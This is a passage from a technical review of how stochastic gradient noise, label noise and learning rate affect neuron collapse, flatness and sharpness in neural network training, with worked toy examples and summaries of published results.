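Shuffling alone seems an unlikely explanation. In the one-weight model with batches of one, each epoch multiplies w by the factor 1 − ηx for every example, and the product doesn't depend on the order. Shuffling therefore removes the fluctuations between epochs but doesn't change the collapse threshold. With larger batches, sampling without replacement reduces the gradient variance only slightly, as long as the batch is a small fraction of the data.

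All these runs also used momentum of 0.9 and weight decay of 0.0005. Weight decay shrinks any weight, and any difference between two neurons, that the loss does not maintain. Over 100,000 steps, it multiplies such a weight by 0.007 at a learning rate of 0.1 but by 0.61 at 0.01, and the usual form of momentum strengthens both effects. Weight decay could therefore produce much of the learning-rate result without gradient noise. Changing the batch size changes the noise but not the decay per step, and that comparison gave the irregular result. The label-noise experiment also held the learning rate fixed, so it is better evidence that noise plays a role, although random labels also weaken the signal.

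Ziyin and colleagues found similar behaviour without momentum. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with batches of 32 for 100,000 steps and randomly replaced some of the labels at each step. When they mapped the results by noise and learning rate, they found a region where the convolutional layers became sparse, with many weights going to zero. Under strong noise, the networks generalised best near the edge of this region.

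In another experiment, Chen and colleagues trained networks at a learning rate of 0.1 for 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000 steps before lowering it to 0.01. Training loss and test accuracy had levelled off by step 10,000. Networks that trained longer at the high rate still had fewer independent neurons and reached higher test accuracy after the learning rate dropped.

The hill may explain this. Lowering the learning rate can make the invariant set repel the weights again, but a weight ten times closer to zero takes an extra ln 10/(μ − ζ²/2) units of time to escape. Longer training at the high rate therefore delays the regrowth of neurons that had been fitting weak or accidental patterns. The experiment is consistent with this, but weight decay also had longer to act in the networks that did best.

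### Noise in many directions

A real neuron has many weights, and noise in many directions can push it away from an invariant set. Let r be the distance from the set, and suppose the noise has the same strength ζr in each of k perpendicular directions that lead off it. Kicks straight towards or away from the set lower the average of ln r by ζ²/2 per unit of time, as on the hill. A sideways kick always increases the distance, by Pythagoras, and each of the k − 1 sideways directions raises ln r by ζ²/2. The total effect of the noise is therefore

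(k − 2) ζ²/2

Noise that acts in one direction pulls a neuron towards zero. Noise in two directions has no net effect, and noise in three or more pushes the neuron away from zero. Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization*, recover Chen and colleagues' threshold for a single direction. They note that when the noise is equally strong in several directions, the slope of the loss or weight decay must trap the neuron at zero.

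Chen and colleagues' condition for many weights contains the same trade-off. Real gradient noise is much stronger in some directions than in others, and noise that multiplies all of a neuron's weights by the same factor acts like noise in a single direction. Whether noise alone can collapse a neuron in a large network therefore depends on the shape of the noise covariance, which the neuron counts do not measure.

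Ramachandran and Sra measured a trapping condition in a small transformer that learned modular arithmetic. They trained it with AdamW, a version of the Adam optimiser that applies weight decay separately. For pairs of hidden units, the condition held at 50 to 62% of checkpoints, and the average motion was inward at 63 to 74% of them. They conclude that weight decay also drives mergers under AdamW.

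Architecture can also affect how far units merge. In a toy comparison using SGD with weight decay, Ramachandran and Sra arranged 32 units either as a binary tree or as a flat layer. The tree merged into a single cluster in 47% of runs, while the flat layer stopped at two clusters. In another toy model, merged units separated again when the task changed, so mergers are not always permanent.

Dead ReLU neurons, which output zero for every input, are hard to revive. In *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024), over 99% of the neurons that died under Adam never revived, while under SGD with momentum about 75% were still dead at the end of training. Dead neurons accumulated much faster when noise was applied only to live neurons, as in SGD, than when it was applied to all neurons. Most revivals under SGD followed a drop in the learning rate, and most of the revived neurons soon died again.

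## Label noise on a curve of perfect solutions

Stochastic collapse moves a network away from a good fit. Gradient noise can also select among networks that already fit perfectly, if the noise persists. Fresh label noise makes it persist, because the training program adds a new random error to the correct label at every step before computing the gradient.

The smallest example is the two-weight network with one training example, whose input and right answer are both 1. The program adds an error ε, which is s or −s with equal probability, so the label noise has variance s². With the residual r = uv − 1 − ε and the loss ½r², one SGD step replaces u by u − ηrv and v by v − ηru. Squaring the new weights and subtracting makes the terms in 2ηruv cancel, which gives the rule already met with contradictory answers:

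u² − v² → (1 − η²r²)(u² − v²)

This identity is exact at any learning rate. Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019) point out in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* that fresh label noise amounts to ordinary SGD on a data set that contains every example twice, once with its answer raised by s and once with it lowered by s. The contradictory answers 0 and 2 in the earlier version of this network are the case s = 1.

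On the curve uv = 1, r² equals s². With η = 0.1 and s = 0.5, each step therefore multiplies the imbalance u² − v² by 0.9975, which halves it in about 280 steps. The weights also wander slightly off the curve, which raises the average of r² and, near u = v, shortens the halving time to about 250 steps. Without label noise, the imbalance stops changing once the fit is exact.

The drift ends at u = v, the flattest solution. The sharpness on the curve is u² + v², and its square equals (u² − v²)² + 4, so reducing the imbalance always reduces the sharpness.

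Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use a similar identity in *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*. If a neuron has incoming weights w and an outgoing weight a, one step on an input x changes |w|² − a² by

−η²r²((w·x)² − a²|x|²)

With a single input of 1, this reduces to the two-weight identity. In a wide network with standard initial weights, a starts much smaller than w, so the change is nearly always negative and the incoming weights shrink. Zhang and colleagues prove that this moves every neuron out of the "lazy" regime, in which weights hardly move and the network acts like a linear model with fixed features. The number of steps this takes scales as 1/(η²s²).

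### Fast jitter, slow drift

Label noise moves the weights in a definite direction along the manifold of minima, even though the noise averages to zero and the loss is level there. Blanc and colleagues found the mechanism. An example is a valley with a level floor, where the loss is ½h(z)ξ² at position z along the floor and distance ξ from it. The curvature h varies along the valley.

Each random label error kicks the weights by ηε∇fᵢ, where fᵢ is the network's output on example i. At an exact fit, the Hessian H is the average of ∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ over the examples, because its other terms are multiplied by the residuals, which are zero. The kicks therefore have covariance η²s²H, so they are larger in directions where the loss curves more sharply and have no component along the curve of perfect solutions.

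A steep valley also pulls the weights back harder, and the two effects cancel. At a small learning rate, the variance of ξ settles at ηs²/2 in every direction across the valley, whatever the curvature. This jitter levels off quickly, within on the order of 1/η steps.

At a distance ξ from the floor, the loss has a slope of ½h′(z)ξ² along the valley. This slope has the same sign on both sides of the floor, so gradient descent moves the weights toward the wider part of the valley whether the noise has kicked them to the left or to the right. Replacing ξ² by its average gives a mean slope of ηs²h′/4, so each step moves the weights along the valley by η²s²h′/4 on average. Nothing pushes them back along the floor, and over about 1/η² steps these movements add up to a distance that does not depend on η.

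With many weights, the slow motion is a descent along the manifold on

(ηs²/4) tr H

In the two-weight network, tr H is u² + v², and this formula makes the imbalance decay by a fraction η²s² per step, which agrees with the exact identity. For batches of B examples with independent label errors, s²/B replaces s². The formula also describes a case of the push that Schmid and Murray derived, in which fluctuations across a valley move the weights towards lower curvature.

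Wentworth's term gives the same answer here. Each example contributes s²∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ to the gradient covariance. By the product rule, the divergence of this matrix is half the gradient of s²|∇fᵢ|² plus a multiple of ∇fᵢ. Since ∇fᵢ points across the valley, it has no component along the manifold. Along the manifold, −∇·D therefore equals −(ηs²/4)∇tr H, so a drift towards low gradient noise is the same as a drift towards flatness. This equivalence does not hold for all noise. When the noise is constant, ∇·D is zero, but the weights still jitter across the valley and drift towards its wide parts.

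The integration rule matters as much as it did for collapse. Every kick in the two-weight network points along (v, u). Under the Stratonovich rule, the ordinary chain rule applies, so motion along (v, u) leaves u² − v² unchanged and the imbalance would never decay. It decays only because SGD evaluates each gradient at the start of the step.

### From a local result to a limit theorem

Blanc and colleagues proved their result near a single perfect solution. If changing the weights can lower the average of |∇fᵢ|² without worsening the fit, SGD with label noise moves them a distance of order η^0.4 within η^−1.6 steps. Otherwise, the weights stay much closer to where they started. At η = 0.01, ignoring constants, the larger move is a distance of 0.16 in about 1,600 steps. This distance shrinks to zero with the learning rate, so the theorem does not show that noise changes where training ends.

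Damian, Ma and Lee (2021) joined many such local stretches together in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*. They proved that SGD with label noise comes close to an approximate stationary point of the loss plus a sharpness penalty, where the gradient of this sum is nearly zero. This point need not be the flattest solution.

Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, described the whole path. They adapted a theorem that Katzenberger had proved in 1991 for random processes with a strong pull towards a manifold. Let Φ(θ) be the point that smooth gradient descent reaches from θ. A kick that smooth descent would undo does not change Φ, so following Φ removes the fast jitter and leaves the slow motion. The theorem assumes that the minima form a smooth manifold, that the loss curves upwards in every direction leading off it, and that training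 starts where smooth descent leads to the manifold. As η goes to zero, the distribution of the weights after T/η² steps then converges to that of Y(T), the solution of

dY = ∂Φ(Y) σ(Y) dW + ½ ∂²Φ(Y)[Σ(Y)] dT

Here σσᵀ = Σ is the noise covariance. The first term is the part of the noise along the manifold. The second term combines the noise covariance with the second derivatives of Φ, and it both keeps Y on the manifold and moves Y along it. The theorem allows any covariance that does not depend on η.

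If Σ = cH on the manifold, as for label noise with c = s², the random term disappears and the motion becomes deterministic:

dY/dT = −(c/4) ∇tr H, taken along the manifold

For s = 0.5, the imbalance in the two-weight network halves when T reaches about 2.8, which takes 280 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 and 28,000 steps at 0.01. The result holds only if label errors are the same size for every output, since anisotropic label noise can favour sharp solutions. Under constant noise that is equally strong in all directions, the weights instead follow, in the limit, a random walk on the manifold that drifts towards a smaller product of the nonzero curvatures. This agrees with the long-run density of 1/√(λ₁λ₂) that Wojtowytsch found for such noise.

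Constant factors in this literature depend on conventions. The factor ¼ assumes a squared error with ½ in front. Blanc and colleagues leave out the ½, which doubles every gradient and changes the drift per step to η²s² times the gradient of the average |∇fᵢ|². Li, Wang and Arora give ½ in their informal introduction and ¼ in their corollary, and the two-weight identity confirms the ¼.

### Larger learning rates and image classifiers

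The theorem of Damian and colleagues does not require a vanishing learning rate. They let each curvature λ contribute

−(1/2η) log(1 − ηλ/2) = λ/4 + ηλ²/16 + …

to a penalty R and multiply R by ηs²/B. For small η this is the trace formula, but as ηλ approaches 2, the largest curvature dominates. The two-weight network shows the reason. Discrete steps make the jitter in a steep valley larger than ηs²/2, which raises the average of r² by a factor of 1/(1 − ηh/2), with h = u² + v². At u = 3, v = ⅓ and η = 0.1, weak label noise therefore reduces the imbalance 1.8 times as fast as the small-η formula predicts. With momentum β in its usual form, the penalty grows by a factor of 1/(1 − β), just as it would if one raised the learning rate by that factor.

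Damian and colleagues also tested whether label noise can improve a network that starts from a bad solution. They trained two ResNet-18 networks to 100% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training photographs, without data augmentation or weight decay. One was trained with full-batch gradient descent and classified 76% of test images correctly. The other was fitted to random labels before the true ones and reached 48%. They continued training both with batches of 256, flipping each label with probability 0.2. The first network matched the test accuracy of ordinary SGD from a random start, and the second came within 1% of it. The Hessian trace fell as test accuracy rose, and both changed faster at higher learning rates.

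The theory predicts this, but flipped labels also penalise very confident outputs, so the network has to change its function even before any slow drift along a manifold begins. The comparison between learning rates is therefore more informative than the recovery itself.

Zhang and colleagues report a smaller gain from an ordinary starting point. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without momentum or weight decay, and flipping labels with probabilities between 0.05 and 0.2 raised its test accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points. The network trained with flipped labels also kept more of its accuracy when they deleted a given share of its weights. In a wider network trained on 64 images, adding label noise to full-batch gradient descent shrank the first-layer weights, as their theorem predicts for linear networks.

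### Sparse regression

In the two-weight network, all solutions on the curve compute the same function. The simplest model in which label noise changes the function is the diagonal linear network. It predicts y from d input features as β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d, like ordinary linear regression, but each coefficient is a difference of two squares:

βⱼ = aⱼ² − bⱼ²

If u = aⱼ + bⱼ and v = aⱼ − bⱼ, then aⱼ² − bⱼ² = uv, so the model consists of one two-weight network per feature. With a loss of ¼r², a step multiplies aⱼ by 1 − ηrxⱼ and bⱼ by 1 + ηrxⱼ, so it multiplies aⱼbⱼ by 1 − η²r²xⱼ². Since u² − v² = 4aⱼbⱼ, this is the identity for the imbalance, written in new coordinates.

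At a perfect fit, the sharpness is proportional to the sum of mⱼ(aⱼ² + bⱼ²), where mⱼ is the average of xⱼ² over the training data. For a given βⱼ, aⱼ² + bⱼ² = √(βⱼ² + 4aⱼ²bⱼ²), which falls to |βⱼ| as the product aⱼbⱼ goes to zero. The flattest perfect fit is therefore the one with the smallest weighted sum of absolute coefficients. Statisticians have long used this penalty, in a method called the Lasso, to find sparse solutions, in which most coefficients are zero. A penalty on squares is lower for two coefficients of ½ than for a single coefficient of 1, because ¼ + ¼ is less than 1. A penalty on absolute values is the same in both cases, so spreading a rule over many features doesn't reduce it.

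Li, Wang and Arora used this to work out how much data the network needs. Suppose that only κ of the d true coefficients are nonzero and that the inputs are random, either Gaussian or ±1. Then SGD with label noise and a small enough learning rate recovers the true coefficients with on the order of κ ln d samples, starting from almost any initial weights. Gradient descent from large initial weights needs on the order of d samples. Large weights barely have to move to fit the data, so the model behaves like ordinary linear regression and spreads the rule over many features. With n Gaussian samples, the expected test error of gradient descent from large weights is at least (1 − n/d) times the sum of the squared true coefficients. For κ = 10 and d = 10,000, a constant multiple of 92 samples is enough for SGD with label noise, whereas gradient descent with 1,000 samples still has an expected error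 of at least 90% of that sum.

These results concern vanishing learning rates. Pillaud-Vivien, Reygner and Flammarion (2022), in *Label noise (stochastic) gradient descent implicitly solves the Lasso for quadratic parametrisation*, studied the SDE at a finite noise level, for a model with nonnegative coefficients βⱼ = θⱼ². By Itô's formula, the logarithm of each coefficient follows

d ln βⱼ = (pull of the data) dt − δmⱼ dt + noise

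where δ is proportional to the learning rate and the variance of the label noise. The term −δmⱼ is the same loss from equal proportional gains and losses that drew a weight to the top of a hill in stochastic collapse. A coefficient survives only if the data pull it up strongly enough to make good this loss. The balance between the two forces is the condition for a minimum of the mean squared error plus δ times the sum of mⱼβⱼ, which is a weighted Lasso.

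They prove that if δ is below a threshold, all unneeded coefficients shrink to zero exponentially, while the needed ones keep fluctuating around nearly correct values, at a distance of order √δ. Above a higher threshold, every coefficient goes to zero, including the needed ones. For Gaussian inputs, the two thresholds are roughly twice the smallest and twice the largest nonzero true coefficient. The proofs don't cover values of δ between the thresholds, and they assume that the unneeded features are not too strongly correlated with the needed ones.

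In a simulation with 40 samples, 100 features and 4 nonzero coefficients, training with label noise found the right features and came within about 0.0016 of the true coefficients. Neither gradient descent nor SGD recovered the sparse rule without label noise. Full-batch gradient descent with label noise did as well as SGD with label noise, so the random batches had no noticeable effect.

The weights mⱼ can make label noise favour a solution that relies on a weaker feature. With a single training example whose features are x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2 and whose answer is 2, the coefficients (2, 0) and (0, 1) both fit. Their weighted sums are 1 × 2 = 2 and 4 × 1 = 4, so label noise selects the first. Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues give the general condition for two positive features, and label noise always selects the smaller one. Gradient descent from very small initial weights selects the larger one,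 because it minimises the unweighted sum, which is 2 for the first solution and 1 for the second. A strong feature makes the gradient for its weight large, which speeds up learning but also amplifies the noise. Rescaling the features beforehand so that all the mⱼ are equal removes this particular preference.

### When the labels are exact

Most training runs add no label noise. If the network can fit every example, the gradient noise then vanishes at the manifold of minima, and so does the drift along it. Wojtowytsch notes that every distribution of runs over the manifold is then stationary, so runs that have reached it stay where they are, whether the solution is flat or sharp. In Wojtowytsch's model with equally strong noise in all directions, flat minima gain an advantage only if the noise is near or above a threshold at which sideways kicks keep the weights from settling. Below that threshold,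 the result should depend on the starting point.

*Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection* (Shalova, Schlichting and Peletier, 2024) compares how fast different kinds of noise move the weights along the manifold. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons at each step, changes the average loss, so it acts directly and takes about 1/(ησ²) steps, where σ² is the noise variance. Label noise adds only a constant to the average loss, so it acts through the jitter and takes about 1/(η²σ²) steps. At η = 0.01 and σ² = 0.01, these are 10,000 and a million steps. Minibatch noise alone produces no movement on either time scale.

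Even wrong labels can be "exact" in this sense if they stay the same throughout training, because a network large enough to memorise its data can fit them and bring the residual to zero. Blanc and colleagues conjecture that data that are hard to fit may act like fresh label noise for as long as the updates remain large.

With exact labels, gradient noise has to act before the fit is complete. The two-weight identity implies that the imbalance shrinks over a whole run by a factor of roughly exp(−η²Σr²), where the sum is over all steps. Suppose η = 0.1 and the right answer is 1. A run that starts at u = 3, v = 0 fits within a few steps and loses 1% of its imbalance. A run that starts at u = 0.1, v = 0 stays near the saddle at zero for longer, takes about 40 steps to fit, and loses 23%. The slower run loses more because r is far from zero for more steps.

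This example has only one training point, so its steps are not random. With several points, full-batch gradient descent on a diagonal linear network shrinks aⱼbⱼ by η² times the square of the average of rxⱼ, while SGD using one point per step shrinks it by η² times the average of the squares. Gradient noise causes the difference, which is η² times the variance of rxⱼ.

Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021), in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, worked out the consequences. They start with every aⱼ and bⱼ equal to α and model SGD by an SDE whose noise vanishes with the loss. Gradient descent from α finds the perfect fit that minimises a certain function of the coefficients. For small α this function behaves like the sum of absolute values, and for large α like the sum of squares. SGD finds the solution that gradient descent would have found from the smaller starting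 value

αⱼ* = α exp(−2ηmⱼ ∫ L dt)

The integral is the area under the loss curve over the entire run. When the loss falls slowly, the area is larger, so the effective starting value is smaller and the solution is sparser. For example, if mⱼ = 1, η = 0.1 and the area is 10, SGD acts like gradient descent started from 0.14α. The theorem holds with high probability for learning rates below a certain bound.

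They tested this on 40 samples with 100 features, of which 5 were active. SGD had a lower validation error than gradient descent for a range of initial values. When two SGD runs differed only in their random draws, the run with the larger area under its loss curve had the lower error. In the most direct test, they ran SGD from α = 0.01, computed the effective starting values from its loss curve, and started gradient descent from those values. Gradient descent converged to almost the same solution as SGD. Simulations of the SDE also closely matched SGD's training and validation losses.

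Slow convergence helps, but a smaller α also makes training take longer, and the benefit depends on where training starts. When the initial weights are very large, the area under the loss curve appears to go to zero in their experiments, so SGD ends up at the same solution as gradient descent. Label noise can remove the effect of a large initial value, which ordinary SGD cannot do. In the formula, label noise adds a quarter of its variance to L at every moment, so the integral keeps growing even after the fit is good. However, the coefficients keep fluctuating for as long as the noise continues.

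### What flatness says about the learned function

The network determines how much we can infer about the function from a solution's flatness. In the two-weight network we can infer nothing, and Blanc and colleagues note more generally that their penalty can take different values for weights that express the same function on the training data.

In other small networks, flatness does restrict the function. Blanc and colleagues studied a ReLU network with one input and two layers of trainable weights. They proved that if the network's curve bends back and forth more often than the data require, a small change to the weights can lower the penalty without worsening the fit. On 12 training points, SGD without label noise produced a different curve from each random start, while SGD with label noise produced similar, simple curves. In another experiment, SGD with label noise recovered a 100 by 100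 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 measurements. Ordinary SGD fitted the measurements equally well but produced the wrong matrix.

Gatmiry, Li and colleagues (2024) prove the strongest result of this kind in *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization*. Their network sums the outputs of m neurons, φ(θⱼ·x), with no trainable second layer. The first and third derivatives of φ must be positive, as for φ(z) = z³ + z, and the training inputs must be linearly independent, so there can be no more examples than input dimensions. They show that in the flattest perfect fit, each neuron contributes an equal share of the output on every training input. Under a further condition on φ, SGD with label noise and a small enough learning rate gets arbitrarily close to such a fit from any starting point. The earlier result of Damian and colleagues guarantees only a stationary point.

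Even here, flatness determines the function only for inputs in the span of the training inputs. Each neuron's gradient is a linear combination of the training inputs, so the part of θⱼ perpendicular to all of them keeps its initial value. If a new input has a component outside that span, the neurons can respond to it differently from one another, and the output depends on the random initialization.

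In an argument they describe as informal, Damian and colleagues connect their penalty to a bound on test error through a measure of how far one can disturb the layers before a prediction changes. The bound covers only new examples from the same source as the training data. The result for sparse regression also depends on the data. Label noise recovers the true rule there because the rule is sparse and the random inputs seldom let one feature stand in for another. If the answer depends a little on each of a hundred features, the same preference for sparse solutions leads away from the true rule.

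In the shape and background example, if the coefficients are squares, βⱼ = θⱼ², sharpness depends only on the sum β₁ + β₂. This sum is the same for every perfect fit, so flatness cannot favor one over another. Each step multiplies θ₁ and θ₂ by the same factor, with or without label noise, so their ratio keeps its initial value.

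## Flat or sharp solutions in deep linear networks

With fresh label noise and a single output, SGD drifts towards the flattest perfect fit. Many researchers expect SGD to behave similarly in general. Huang and Deng describe the current view as being that SGD typically prefers flat regions, and *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) derives an exponential preference for flat minima from a model of SGD's long-run distribution.

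Yet sharpness often rises during training. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reports that under full-batch gradient descent, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian climbs to about 2/η, where gradient descent becomes unstable, and then stays close to that value. After a drop in the learning rate it started climbing again at once. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) describes the usual course, for SGD as well, as a short dip followed by a sustained rise. (In this literature, sharpness means the largest eigenvalue rather than the trace.)

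These findings partly answer different questions. One can compare SGD with full-batch training at the same learning rate, or the end of a run with its beginning. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, studied the first comparison. Suppose the slope of the loss raises the sharpness at a rate a, while oscillations of mean square size x² across the valley lower it at a rate bx²/2. The two rates balance when x² = 2a/b. In full-batch training, the weights oscillate that much only at the edge of instability. Gradient noise adds to the oscillation, so under SGD the balance comes earlier, at a sharpness of about

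2/η − ηbσ²/(4a)

where σ² is the variance of the batch gradient along the steepest direction. Smaller batches therefore give flatter solutions, and Liao and colleagues report quantitative agreement in several kinds of network trained on CIFAR-10. Sharpness can thus rise throughout an SGD run and still end lower than it would have without the noise.

The second comparison depends on where the run starts. In *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained a small network on CIFAR-10 from one starting point with ten optimisers and a wide range of learning rates. The final sharpness was below its initial value at low rates, could be well above it at intermediate rates, and was inversely proportional to the learning rate at high rates. Every run had 200,000 steps, so the runs at low rates also covered much less training time (learning rate times steps).

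Deep linear networks meet both requirements for finding out what SGD itself prefers. They have equally good solutions that differ in sharpness, and the solution SGD finally reaches does not depend on where it starts.

### Equally good solutions of any sharpness

A linear network with two layers computes f(x) = W₂W₁x. Multiplying W₁ by a number c and dividing W₂ by c leaves every output unchanged. The curve uv = 1 is the simplest case of this rescaling symmetry. Replacing W₂ by W₂A and W₁ by A⁻¹W₁, for any invertible matrix A, also leaves every output unchanged.

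Let the network have two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs. The inputs are independent with mean zero and variance 1, and the right answer is the input itself plus label noise, y = x + ε. With the loss ½|y − f(x)|², every pair of matrices with W₂W₁ = I is a minimum, where I is the identity matrix. The sharpness of such a minimum is

T = 2|W₁|² + 2|W₂|²

where |W|² is the sum of the squared entries. Since |W₁ − W₂ᵀ|² cannot be negative, |W₁|² + |W₂|² is at least twice the trace of W₂W₁, which is 4. No solution can therefore have a sharpness below 8, and W₁ = W₂ = I reaches this value. Rescaling that solution by c gives 4(c² + 1/c²), which is about 36 for c = 3 and 400 for c = 10. There is no upper limit.

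Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, split the final sharpness into the minimum that any solution must have, which is 8 here, and the excess above it. Only the excess can count as a preference of the algorithm.

### The modified loss

To determine which solution SGD selects, Xu and colleagues do not solve the equations of SGD. They assume that SGD minimises a modified loss.

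Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, derive this loss by matching one large step with many small ones. Let g be the gradient of one batch's loss and H its Hessian. One SGD step moves the weights by −ηg. Now divide the step into n smaller steps of size η/n on the same batch. After the first, the gradient has changed to about g − (η/n)Hg, after the second to g − (2η/n)Hg, and so on. Adding up all n steps for large n gives

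−ηg + (η²/2)Hg

The small steps end up in a slightly different place because they follow the gradient as it changes. Adding a penalty to the loss can correct this difference. The penalty's gradient must be (η/2)Hg, and since the gradient of |g|² is 2Hg, the penalty is (η/4)|g|².

In a valley of curvature λ with ηλ = 0.1, one step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 0.9. Over the same time, smooth descent multiplies it by 0.9048 without the penalty and by 0.9003 with it. *Implicit Gradient Regularization* (2020) derives the full-batch version of the penalty and shows that it reduces the error per step from order η² to order η³. *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023) gives the version for a single batch.

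Averaging over batches gives the modified loss for SGD:

F = L + (η/4) E|ĝ|² = L + (η/4)|∇L|² + (η/4B) tr Σ

The full-batch penalty |∇L|² is zero at every minimum, so it cannot favour one minimum over another, but the last term can if the gradients of individual examples still differ there.

The result of the averaging depends on how SGD draws its batches. If it draws them independently, its mean step is exactly −η∇L, which contains no push against tr Σ. *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith, Dherin and colleagues, 2021) derives the averaged formula for shuffled data. The formula describes the position after one epoch, averaged over all orders of the batches. For a single weight on a level loss, its push produces a speed of −D′/2, the same as in the two-example calculation for shuffled data.

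The derivation by Smith and colleagues also requires the number of steps per epoch times the learning rate to be small. In their main experiment, which trained a residual network on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 in batches of 32, the best learning rate was 1/64, so this product was about 24. They call the assumption "an extreme approximation" and add that the modified loss cannot describe training close to instability.

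Still, their experiments support the idea. When they trained at a learning rate of 1/512 and added the penalty explicitly, test accuracy rose. The best penalty coefficient was 1/64, the same as the best learning rate without the penalty. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang noticed a related effect in a ResNet-18. The squared gradients grew when the learning rate first dropped, as one would expect if a high learning rate had kept them small.

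In another experiment, Smith and colleagues took n small steps on each batch before drawing the next one. To first order, the total movement per batch has the same mean and covariance as one large step, but the penalty is n times weaker. With the best learning rate for each n, test accuracy fell from 93.5% for n = 1 to 88.8% for n = 16. Taking many small steps on one batch lets the strength of a random push change during the push. A large n therefore moves SGD from the Itô integration rule towards the Stratonovich rule, under which the two-weight network would keep its imbalance.

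### Unequal noise in two outputs

As η goes to zero, the minimum of F approaches the minimum of L with the smallest E|ĝ|². Xu and colleagues call E|ĝ|² the gradient fluctuation. Where the full gradient is zero, it equals the total variance of the batch gradient.

In the network with two outputs, let the label noise be independent of the inputs and have variances s₁² and s₂². It is enough to consider diagonal matrices, in which hidden unit i has an incoming weight aᵢ and an outgoing weight 1/aᵢ. For batches of one, the fluctuation is

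(s₁² + s₂²)(a₁² + a₂²) + 2(s₁²/a₁² + s₂²/a₂²)

The first part comes from the second layer, whose gradient is the output error times the hidden units' activity. The second part comes from the first layer, whose gradient contains the error passed back through the outgoing weights.

If both variances equal s², the fluctuation is s² times the sharpness, so the solution with the smallest fluctuation is also the flattest, with a sharpness of 8.

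Now let the variances be 100 and 1. Setting the derivatives to zero gives a₁⁴ = 200/101 and a₂⁴ = 2/101, so a₁² is 1.41 and a₂² is 0.14. The sharpness is

2(1.41 + 0.14) + 2(0.71 + 7.11) ≈ 18.7

Compared with the flattest solution, the fluctuation has fallen from 404 to 313 while the sharpness has more than doubled. The second hidden unit causes most of the increase in sharpness. Its activity multiplies the errors of both outputs, including the very noisy one, so a small incoming weight reduces the noise in the second layer. The outgoing weight must then be large to keep the output right, but it passes back only the error of the quiet output, so it adds little noise to the first layer. But the curvature does not depend on the size of the errors, so the large outgoing weight still adds 14.2 to the sharpness.

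Xu and colleagues solved the same problem for any depth, any input covariance and any linear teacher (the matrix that generates the right answers). As η goes to zero, all global minima of F have the same sharpness, whatever the initial weights. For a full-rank teacher like this one, these minima are the flattest solutions only if the label noise is equally strong in every output and uncorrelated between outputs. The sharpness grows at least as fast as √κ and at most as fast as κ, where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest noise variance.

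Moderate imbalances raise the sharpness only slightly, though. In the two-output example, a variance ratio of 4 raises it from 8 to 8.5, while a ratio of 10,000 raises it to about 146.

For more general networks near a good fit, Xu and colleagues show that the fluctuation lies between the sharpness times the smallest noise variance and the sharpness times the largest. (Their printed inequality has the two quantities exchanged.) The bound is tight when all outputs are equally noisy and nearly useless when their noise variances differ greatly. It also explains why most theoretical studies of label noise found only flattening, since a network with one output has only one noise variance.

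### Tests in small nonlinear networks

Xu and colleagues first trained three-layer linear networks with two outputs. When the noise in both outputs had a standard deviation of 10, the networks reached the minimum sharpness, which is 12 at this depth. When the standard deviations were 10 and 0.1, the sharpness rose during training, and their formula gives a final value of about 258.

They then switched one such run from SGD to full-batch gradient descent while the sharpness was still rising, and the rise stopped. This is good evidence for the mechanism, since only minibatch gradients can keep moving the weights along the manifold. The result also distinguishes this sharpening from the rise towards 2/η, which occurs under full-batch training. The model of Xu and colleagues does not explain that rise. They also leave open whether a high learning rate would suppress the sharpening they found.

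Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison in ReLU networks, recurrent networks and transformers, mostly using student networks with four hidden units that learned from teachers with a hundred. They used both squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. In every architecture, more unequal label noise led to sharper solutions. The effect levelled off at extreme noise ratios, which they attribute to limited training time. A network with 128 hidden units trained on images of handwritten digits also reached a sharper solution when half of the ten label entries received noise of standard deviation 10 and the other half received noise of standard deviation 1.

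Two features of these tests limit what one can infer about ordinary training. The main comparisons used variance ratios of 10,000, far above the range in which the linear model gives a small effect. The runs with equal noise also had more total noise, about eight times as much for the transformer. The overall noise level does not affect the final sharpness in a linear network, but strong noise can change the function a nonlinear student learns, and therefore its sharpness.

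Xu and colleagues suggest that language models may have the required imbalance, because words like "the" are much easier to predict than nouns and verbs, but they did not test this on text.

### Noise equilibria

An argument based on symmetry leads to the same solutions without the modified loss. Because rescaling a hidden unit leaves the loss of every example unchanged, the gradient of each example is perpendicular to that change of the weights. Smooth gradient descent therefore never changes the difference between the unit's squared incoming and outgoing weights. A finite SGD step changes it by

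η²(|g_in|² − |g_out|²)

where g_in and g_out are the batch gradients for the incoming and outgoing weights. In the two-weight network, this is the exact identity for the imbalance u² − v².

So the side with the larger gradients grows. Multiplying the incoming weights by a factor c and dividing the outgoing ones by c divides the incoming gradients by c and multiplies the outgoing ones by c. The difference between the two gradients therefore decreases until they have the same mean square. Ziyin, Wang and colleagues call such a point a noise equilibrium in *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024).

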